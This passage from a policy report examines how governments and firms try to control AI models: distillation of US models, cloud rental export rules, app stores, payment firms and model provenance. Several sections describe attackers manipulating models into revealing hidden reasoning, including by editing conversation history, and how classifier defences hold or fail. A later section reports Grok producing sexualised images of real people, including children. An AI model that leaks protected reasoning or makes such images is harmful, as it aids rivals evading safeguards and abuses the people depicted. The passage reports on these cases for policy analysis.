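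US officials made a more specific accusation after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the company had trained K3 on Fable's answers. He said Moonshot had its own system for distilling US models at scale and kept changing how it accessed them to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Kratsios published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

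The dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of K3's ability. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and K3 launched on 16 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of ordinary access. That was perhaps enough to improve a model in the last stages of training. Older US models could have contributed for much longer.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, questions how much of a model's ability distillation explains. In February, Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and only 150,000 from DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's models are among the best in China. Distillation is also common among US companies. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled some of OpenAI's models. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities before Congress passes strict new laws.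 In the meantime, Sokhansanj wants the government to act against fake accounts and help companies share information about them.

Sokhansanj also argues that distillation is not model theft. A distiller never sees the weights and usually gets only answers that any paying customer could get. Sokhansanj allowed that the legal case would be stronger if distillers were obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* provided some, describing an attempt that began in early July to extract the internal reasoning its models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning and did not break into any database. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked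 part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

### How well the defences work

Hidden reasoning is valuable to a rival because it shows how the model solved a problem, not just the solution. Anthropic tested this by training models on the output of Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese news report on the findings, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

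Anthropic has therefore concentrated on protecting the reasoning. On 12 October, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it said that early evidence showed a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. 许 describes three layers of defence:

1. Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning. Customers with newer API accounts cannot edit a conversation's history, a step that attackers had used to get at protected reasoning, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
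2. Classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. Anthropic says they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.
3. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. These defences cost it money, because distillers pay for access and it has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of their business.

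On 20 November OpenAI described similar measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

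Both companies measured how much reasoning gets out, which is different from how much rivals learn. Anthropic reported that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That figure presumably leaves out any extraction Anthropic failed to notice. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences look effective right after distillation but fail once the copier trains its model further by trial and error. OpenAI's tests were more encouraging, because models that learned from exact reasoning stayed ahead of those that learned from summaries even after a little of this extra training.

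Distillers can also switch to a developer with weaker defences, so Anthropic is urging its competitors to adopt defences like its own. If distillation explains much of the progress in China and the defences work, the gap between closed and open models, which AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months, should start to widen in 2027, though this is a rough check.

### One operator or many

The five conditions for a working chokepoint show how much depends on who has the weights.

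| Condition | Fable 5 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Anthropic and three cloud companies that offer its models | Any firm with enough chips |
| Within reach of the law | Yes, in the United States | Only some hosts, in any one country |
| Visible use | Anthropic sees requests, but not always who is behind them | Each host sees only its own customers |
| Poor substitutes | For the most advanced hacking, but not for simpler tasks | No, since customers can choose another host |
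| Continuing need | Yes, unless a rival distils the model | Only for people without their own hardware |

In June, Anthropic defended itself by showing that other companies' models could do the same work as Fable 5. This was a good argument against the order, but it also meant that shutting down Fable 5 could not keep that ability from anyone. A shutdown does more to contain abilities that only closed models have. In the British and American tests on browser flaws, for example, the best closed models often hijacked the target and K3 never did. But each shutdown also gives customers a reason to move to open models, which no government can withdraw.

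A company that hosts K3 can use most of the same tools as Anthropic. But a customer banned by one host can go to another, and a host with strict filters may lose business to one without them. For the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights, Moonshot ran the only public service, so the Chinese government could have had it shut down. Since the weights were released on 27 July 2026, no government has been able to shut down public access to K3 with a single order.

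## Can cloud providers act as gatekeepers?

Cloud providers can act as gatekeepers for customers who need hundreds of advanced chips at once, because few companies can supply that many and such customers are hard to overlook. They can do much less about someone who rents eight chips for a day to run a copy of Kimi K3. US law has begun to reflect this difference. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but its threshold is well above what a criminal group would need.

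### What a provider can see

Cloud companies sell computing in three main forms, and what they can see depends on which one the customer buys.

| Service | What the customer gets | How a customer could use Kimi K3 | What the provider normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines (infrastructure as a service) | Computers with chips, on which the customer installs everything | Rent eight or more chips and load the weights | Account, payment, number of chips, hours, volume of traffic |
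| Managed platform (platform as a service) | Tools for training or running models, which the provider maintains | Upload the weights and let the platform run them | All of that, plus the type of job and often the model |
| Finished software (software as a service) | A working model, through a website or API | Send questions to the host's copy | All of that, plus the questions and answers |

A company that rents out machines could often look inside them, but it normally promises customers not to, and some newer chips can encrypt their work so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It always has the billing records, though. From those it can estimate how much computing a customer has done:

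operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a customer who kept 20,000 H100s busy for five months would perform about 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned US control on weights. The provider would know the type of chip, how many the customer used and for how long, but not what percentage of peak speed they achieved.

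Providers may also be able to tell training from inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could do this with non-confidential information that they mostly already hold. A training run typically keeps a fixed block of chips busy for weeks. The chips exchange results after every step, so traffic inside the data centre follows a regular rhythm, while little data goes in or out. A model that serves the public gets a constant stream of small requests from the internet, more of them during the day, and its chips work in small groups that exchange little data with each other.

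Even electricity use can reveal which program a computer is running. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert measured the power consumption of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific programs. From those measurements alone, they could identify programs with precision and recall of up to 95%, meaning few false alarms and few misses. But they were looking for programs they already knew, and nobody was trying to fool them. A customer who wanted to avoid detection could run meaningless calculations to disguise the pattern or divide the job between several providers.

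Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, the model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good the answers are, so much of the training run is inference. A company that uses a model to process millions of documents overnight is running inference, but its work may look more like training because there is no stream of requests from the public.

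For a copied model, the bigger problem is that the harm comes from inference. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network and one that repairs a company's software probably make similar demands on the chips. A provider may notice if one of its machines probes other networks, and cloud companies already act on complaints about such probing. An attacker can avoid detection this way by running the model on the rented machine and launching the attack from elsewhere. Classifying workloads is therefore more useful for enforcing a rule about training than for catching misuse.

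### Why renting a chip was not an export

For most of the time that the United States has restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips abroad. The chips stayed where they were, and the customers received the results of the calculations. This was lawful because of an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2009, long before anyone trained large AI models. According to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

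Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at their foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applied (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but could rent them from a Malaysian data centre without one.

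Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. US officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Even lawful rentals worry officials because they give a company with many Chinese customers a good explanation for buying huge numbers of chips, and inspectors then have to establish that the chips are still in the data centre.

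The Biden administration first tried to address cloud access by identifying customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would mainly have learned who was renting computing power, although the proposal also let them restrict particular customers or countries. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order on which the reporting requirement was based.

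Customer checks came back in a narrower form in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. One condition requires customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. A Chinese data centre can therefore be responsible for enforcing part of a US export rule, and US officials cannot easily verify that it does so.

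### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more general solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau clear authority over remote use of controlled items. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the chip controls. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has its own version, and the differences matter for AI models as well as chips.

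*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the Senate version of the bill covers only rented machines. That version applies to the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, to companies located or headquartered there, and to anyone else under those countries' jurisdiction. A Chinese developer could avoid it by training on a managed platform that uses the same chips. IAPS therefore recommends extending the bill to managed platforms, including any service that lets a customer train, fine-tune or run an AI model.

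The House version defines remote access so broadly that it appears to include finished software. This could allow the Bureau to control who uses American AI models, which is what it tried to do in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. IAPS doesn't think this is a reason to reject the House version. It suggests Congress could use the bill to set out what the Bureau can and cannot control, so that officials would no longer have to rely on laws that fit AI models badly. But if Congress drafts the bill carelessly, it could also give officials sweeping power over ordinary software services.

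The choice between the versions depends on what Congress wants to control. If it wants to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on American chips, the bill only has to cover rented machines and managed platforms. The bill has to cover finished software only if Congress also wants to control what people can do with existing models, and it would work better on closed models than on open ones. Officials could cut a Chinese customer off from an American host of Kimi K3, but that customer could use a host in China instead.

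### How much computing power China rents

IAPS estimates that renting computing power abroad could raise China's access to advanced AI computing by at least 60% in 2026. It takes reports that Chinese companies could be using the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad and divides that number by China's other advanced computing power. Its brief does not give the second number, but the percentage implies about 1.1 million H100s.

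Both numbers are uncertain. Chinese companies have little reason to publish what they rent, and China's own stock includes domestic and smuggled chips that nobody can count precisely. Converting different chips into H100 equivalents also ignores differences in memory and networking, which affect how useful they are for training. Even if the true figure were half as large, renting would be one of China's main sources of advanced computing power. The United States could also cut off rented access, whereas it can't recall chips that are already in China.

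### What the November rule requires

The new rule leaves much of the 2009 opinion standing, because it puts the licence requirement on the chips and not on the cloud service. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and it applies whether the access is direct or through an intermediary. Officials will decide applications case by case.

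The rule covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. This part of the rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that chip makers also buy separately. Morrison Foerster points out that foreign companies cannot use the usual exemption for products with only a little American content. A server maker in another country therefore cannot avoid the rule by putting controlled chips into a mostly foreign machine.

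Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in the listed countries. The duties continue after the sale:

- If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. This applies even if that owner was not involved in the original sale.
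- A data centre that was already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

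The threshold, equal to 760 H100s, is very little computing power for training a frontier model. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The 670,000 H100s in IAPS's estimate are about 880 times the threshold. But the threshold is high for running an existing model. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for K3 would reach only about a third of it, even if each were four times as fast as an H100.

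A company might try to stay below the threshold by renting from many data centres. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole, even if only digitally connected. This should catch most attempts to split a training run, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. It may not catch a company that spreads inference over several unconnected data centres, since each can answer users' questions without the others. Officials say they want to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold seems better suited to stopping training.

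### Exemptions and the five extra countries

The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which determine what people see in online shops and on social media. The Bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security. They are also a large business for Chinese companies that operate abroad, so data centres would have lost many ordinary customers under a complete ban.

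This exemption makes it important to tell workloads apart, because recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips. A company that rents a thousand chips for recommendations could use some of them to train a language model. A data centre that wants to rely on the exemption will have to trust what the customer says the chips are for or look for signs of other work. "Knowledge" under the export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider can't safely ignore obvious signs. But it is unclear how hard a provider has to look, and that will largely determine how well the exemption works.

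A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Officials consider these countries unusually likely to be used as a route to China, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports on the chips are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

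The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, since a local competitor has to wait for a licence to buy the same chips. It may also help Washington to enforce the rest of the rule. If more of the region's chips belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, officials will have fewer companies to watch, all within easy reach of US courts. However, the exemption covers only the requirement for those five countries, so the American companies would still need a licence to provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

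Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside the rule, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. Moving chips from a US warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is neither an export nor a foreign transfer. A Chinese company that loses its Malaysian provider might therefore try to rent chips in the United States, where providers are easier to monitor but the Bureau has no clear authority over the service. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau that authority.

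### How people responded

Supporters of tougher controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the rule closed loopholes China had been using for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Several tougher bills are still before the Senate, including one to let Congress review licences for advanced chips and another to make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match US restrictions.

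Morrison Foerster was more critical of the legal basis, calling some of the Bureau's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". It expected companies to question the threshold and how officials add up linked data centres. A data centre operator could argue that it bought its chips lawfully, relied on the 2009 opinion, and has not exported anything since. But the Bureau says a change in how someone uses a chip can itself be a transfer that needs a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change before the deadline for existing customers.

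The Bureau had announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The arrangement followed a public dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

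That remark points to a weakness that a clearer legal basis would not fix. Because officials decide licences case by case, they can approve rentals while relations with China are good and refuse them when relations worsen. The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Although cloud providers can identify their Chinese customers, they can't predict which ones Washington will let them keep. As of early December, the first deadline was more than two months away, so there was no evidence yet of how officials would use this discretion.

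If the United States does enforce the rule, its power will come mainly from controlling the future supply of chips. It cannot easily seize chips from a data centre in Johor, but it can refuse to let the owner buy more. It can also restrict imports, tighten export rules for countries that tolerate evasion, and put companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A data centre company that wants to keep growing therefore has a strong reason to comply, though a company that is content with its current chips and sells little to the United States has much less to lose.

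### American hosts of Chinese models

The November rule applies to Chinese companies using American chips. It does not stop American companies from running Chinese models, which any of them can do once the weights are public. For example, a cloud company in Texas can offer K3 to customers in Ohio without exporting anything.

A draft order in Washington would have made US companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Liability would give hosts a reason to check customers, keep records and filter requests, but also a reason to stop offering the models. The largest companies have the most to lose in court and would probably stop first, leaving the business to small hosts that could not pay for a serious breach. A victim would also have to show which host the attacker had used, which could be difficult because the same weights are available from many hosts and on private machines.

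If American hosts dropped Chinese models, they would also harm defenders. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion into its systems because it had its own servers, but a smaller organisation would have needed someone to host the model. Some of the hosts' customers would turn to the developers' own services in China, where their activity would be less visible to US officials and could be more visible to China's government.

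Officials could also put Chinese developers on the Entity List. This would do little about models that are already public, because the list restricts what companies can send to a listed firm but not what they can download from it. An American host that has downloaded K3 needs nothing more from Moonshot to keep running it. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to get technology for its next model, but Chinese companies already need licences for advanced chips and now for large amounts of rented computing power.

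Some of the companies that would have to enforce restrictions on hosting have argued for open weights. Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, signed the joint statement of July 2026, as did NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of the hosts. Both earn money when people run open models. By December, the US government had not decided whether hosts must enforce such restrictions. The November rule does not make hosts liable, and it mentions the Entity List only as a penalty for foreigners who help others evade it. The Remote Access Security Act had passed only the House by mid-November.

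### Large renters and small ones

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's largest data centres, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). Meta has used its data centres mainly for its own services, so the other three are the main companies renting out computing power. Synergy Research Group put their combined share of world spending on cloud infrastructure at about 63% in mid-2025. A customer who wants 20,000 advanced chips in one place has few possible suppliers, and most of them are American.

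Below that size the market is much more crowded. Spheron, Hyperstack, Thunder Compute and Vast.ai, all smaller providers, advertise ways to use Kimi K3. Vast.ai is a marketplace where people rent out their own machines, so each listing may have a different owner. Officials could require everyone who rents out chips at this scale to check their customers, but they would have to find and inspect hundreds of small businesses in many countries, and a customer who wants eight chips needs only one that is careless about the checks.

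US law can reach many foreign data centres because they depend on American chips, but this does not work for Chinese cloud companies, which can use domestic chips and the American ones they already have. Their chips are scarcer and often slower, which is why renting computing power abroad matters so much to China's AI developers. But these companies are a good substitute for someone who only wants to run an open model and may not mind slower answers.

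A provider can cut off a customer at any time, but this works best against companies that need a lot of computing for months. Moving a training run of thousands of chips to another provider takes time, and other providers may not have room for it. But an attacker with a copy of K3 can move to another host in an afternoon. An attack may also need less than $50 of computing, so it may be over before the provider notices it.

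## Can app stores, model repositories and payment firms limit what people use?

App stores, model repositories and payment firms can make an AI product harder to find, install or sell. This discourages casual users, but in the main cases since 2025 the underlying model stayed available. Governments can also refuse to buy products built on a model they distrust, although they may struggle to tell which model a product was built on.

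### The DeepSeek app in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can later remove an app from a single country's store. Copies already installed normally keep working, as VPN apps did in China.

The chatbot app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became hugely popular in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The app disappeared from both Italian app stores the next day, before the authority had ordered anything. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority used EU privacy law to ban the company from processing Italians' data.

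South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app on 15 February, and the app returned in late April. People who already had it could keep using it, and the website still worked. The suspension's effect is hard to measure because use was already falling. Mobile Index, a Korean analytics service, estimated that the app's daily users fell from about 190,000 on 28 January to about 75,000 a week later.

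Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or make the app's data transfers to China lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. App stores have to consider such a notice but do not have to agree with it. Neither company announced a removal that summer.

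All three regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, not to what its model could do. The weights stayed on Hugging Face, and people could run them without sending any data to China. That may satisfy a privacy regulator, but it would do little to help a regulator worried about people using the model for hacking.

### Fake nude images and Grok

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make fake nude images of real people. Together they had about 705 million downloads, but many were general image editors, so most downloads probably had nothing to do with nudity. Apple said it removed 28 apps, and Google suspended several. Both acted under their own rules against sexual content, without a court order. Two apps soon returned to Apple's store after their developers submitted new versions.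 The removals did not affect the image models that such apps use.

The stores were more cautious with a large company. That same month, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X fixed the problem. The senators could not order the removal, so they cited the stores' terms.

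Both apps stayed in the US stores. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks. X first limited some image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. The threat of removal from the stores may have helped bring about these changes, but British and Californian officials had also opened investigations. Grok remained available, and the restrictions came from the company running it.

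### Repositories and the copies they leave behind

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The company can delete a model or disable access to it. Developers can also "gate" a model, requiring people to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. Some developers approve each request themselves.

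Restricting who can download a model works only until someone with access shares the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that hosted copies but could not recall the rest. Licence conditions are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

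Removal by the repository has the same weakness. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can also pass on modified versions, so one person who strips out a model's safeguards can supply many others. The admission is notable because Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, helped produce the framework and has an interest in keeping open release acceptable.

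### Civitai and its card processor

Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and processors that handle a website's payments, and rarely deal with the website directly. Those banks and processors can drop a customer that breaks the rules or seems too risky. A bank that drops a business for certain violations must also add it to a shared list that other banks check, which makes it hard for the business to find another bank.

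Civitai is a site where people share image models, including small add-ons that teach a model to draw a particular person. Its card processor stopped serving it in May 2025 because the site allowed AI-generated sexual content. No government ordered this, and Civitai said the content was legal and moderated. The site stayed online and turned to other payment methods, such as cryptocurrency. That same month it banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment firms.

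The ban affected a large collection of models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. By mid-July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models Civitai removed to Hugging Face. The two counts do not cover exactly the same files, and there were probably copies elsewhere. Even so, they suggest that many of the models became harder to find, while thousands could still be found with a simple search. The deepfake models are add-ons to general image models, which stayed on Civitai.

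### Governments as buyers

A government can stop buying AI without a distributor's help. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes purchasing bans as a central part of the US response, in place of a general ban. The 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using certain AI, with case-by-case waivers, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The ban covers AI developed by DeepSeek, its founding investment firm High Flyer, and entities associated with High Flyer, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

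Contractors will probably have to certify that they comply. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* warns that the requirement could extend to subcontractors and suppliers, and that a false certification could violate the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. A supplier may find it simpler to avoid the banned models altogether than to keep them out of just its government work, so the ban could also affect some private use.

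A wider ban has moved more slowly. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would have officials list any AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops, according to Congress.wiki's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). SecurityWeek noted at the time that nobody knew how much of this AI federal agencies were using. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), a later House bill, also relies on government purchasing.

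These bans do not stop companies with no government contracts from using Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In November 2026 officials were considering a rule that would make such companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. The aim was to discourage this use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

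Two House committees argued that month that the government should act before these models become hard to replace. They compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also acknowledged that modified versions of a model are much harder to find than a radio on a tower, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

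### Proving what a model came from

A ban on one named model would be easy to avoid by renaming the model. The 2026 defence act therefore also covers "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, though Freshfields thinks it is unclear how far that extends. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 deals with "derivative models". A derivative is generally a model made from another, but the connection can be close or distant.

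| How someone made the new model | What it shares with the original | How an inspector might tell |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or compressed it | Nearly everything | Compare the weights |
| Trained it further | Most of the weights, slightly changed | Compare the weights |
| Merged it with other models | A blend of several sets of weights | Compare with each possible parent |
| Distilled it | Some behaviour, but no weights | Check training records or look for shared quirks |

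Comparing weights can show very clearly whether one model was derived from another. An inspector lists the weights of two models of the same design in the same order and calculates the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers, it is typically around 1/√*n*, or about 0.000006 for 27 billion weights. If someone has trained a model only a little further, its similarity to the original usually stays close to 1. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could reorder the artificial neurons in each layer, which changes the list but not the model's answers. Inspectors can often match the neurons up, but only if they have both sets of weights, and a vendor that offers its model through an API may not hand them over.

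In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user found out because "kimi" appeared in the model's internal name. The company confirmed it, but said the original accounted for only about a quarter of the computing spent on the finished model. It is hard to say whether a purchasing ban on Moonshot's models should cover Composer 2, because its weights descend from a Chinese model but an American company did most of the training. Anysphere was among the companies that received letters in April, when the House committees began their investigation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

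Lawmakers could instead demand records. An amendment in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made AI contractors keep enough documentation to verify where all their training data came from. Section 1634 of the Senate's 2027 bill would similarly make the largest contractors report on security and on any concerning behaviour of their models, including models that other companies developed (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The Pentagon could tell a contractor to get the information from the original developer. But a contractor that downloaded a model may have no relationship with its developer, and a Chinese company has little reason to answer the Pentagon's questions.

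Section 1650 would require vendors to cite sources in a model's answers, but those citations would not reveal the model's ancestry. The bill explicitly leaves vendors free to train on data from any source. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026, and the Congressional Record lists amendments that senators submitted later. The House and Senate normally negotiate the final text of the annual defence act, so any of these sections could still change.

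### Casual and determined users

The five conditions for a working chokepoint give each distributor a different weakness.

| | Few operators | Within reach of the law | Visible use | Poor substitutes | Continuing need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Yes, mainly Apple and Google | Yes | Which apps people install, but not what they ask them | Partly, since many services also work in a browser | Only for new installations and updates |
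| Repositories | Hugging Face is the largest | Yes, but China's ModelScope is beyond US reach | Downloads only | No, because people can share files directly | No |
| Card networks | Yes | Yes | Sellers and amounts | Partly, since cryptocurrency is less convenient | Yes for paid services, no for free files |
| Government buyers | Yes | Yes, through contracts | Only what suppliers reveal | Suppliers can sell to others | Yes, while suppliers want contracts |

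These distributors can do little about a determined hacker, who needs none of them after getting a copy of the weights.

Fake nude images are different, because much of the harm comes from people who would not make much effort. A teenager who can use an app to make a fake nude of a classmate may never learn to install an image model. The Oxford researchers found that making a deepfake add-on takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer, so the extra effort will not stop everyone. But removing apps and cutting off payments could still prevent a good deal of abuse. It is uncertain whether these measures have done so, because victims are harder to count than downloads and copies.

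### Private rules without a hearing

Critics object that these companies make rules for the public without a public process. Civitai lost its card payments over content it considered legal, and it could not appeal to a judge. Two payment networks can in practice set one standard for many countries. Officials can also pressure a company to do something they could not lawfully order. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech they dislike.

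The companies can reply that they have their own legal duties and reputations, and that nobody has a right to be in a particular store. They can also act in days, whereas a new law takes years. Their defence is fairly good for a repository, since developers can publish elsewhere. It is weaker for Apple, because in most countries iPhone owners have no other store, and for the card networks, because few businesses can do without them.

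Lawmakers can require a fairer process without taking these decisions away from companies. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires app stores to give reasons when they remove an app there, and larger platforms must also handle complaints and take part in independent dispute settlement. The act does not impose those duties on card networks. A purchasing ban at least has a public text that legislators voted on and that suppliers can challenge in court.

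The rules also seem harder on small companies. Unlike Civitai, X could still take card payments when it restricted Grok's image generation to subscribers.

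## Does control end up resting on proving who the user is?

Control over the most dangerous abilities of closed models increasingly rests on proving who the user is. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask security researchers for identity documents before loosening their models' safeguards. These checks make misuse harder, but they don't stop someone from using another person's account, and anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model avoids them.

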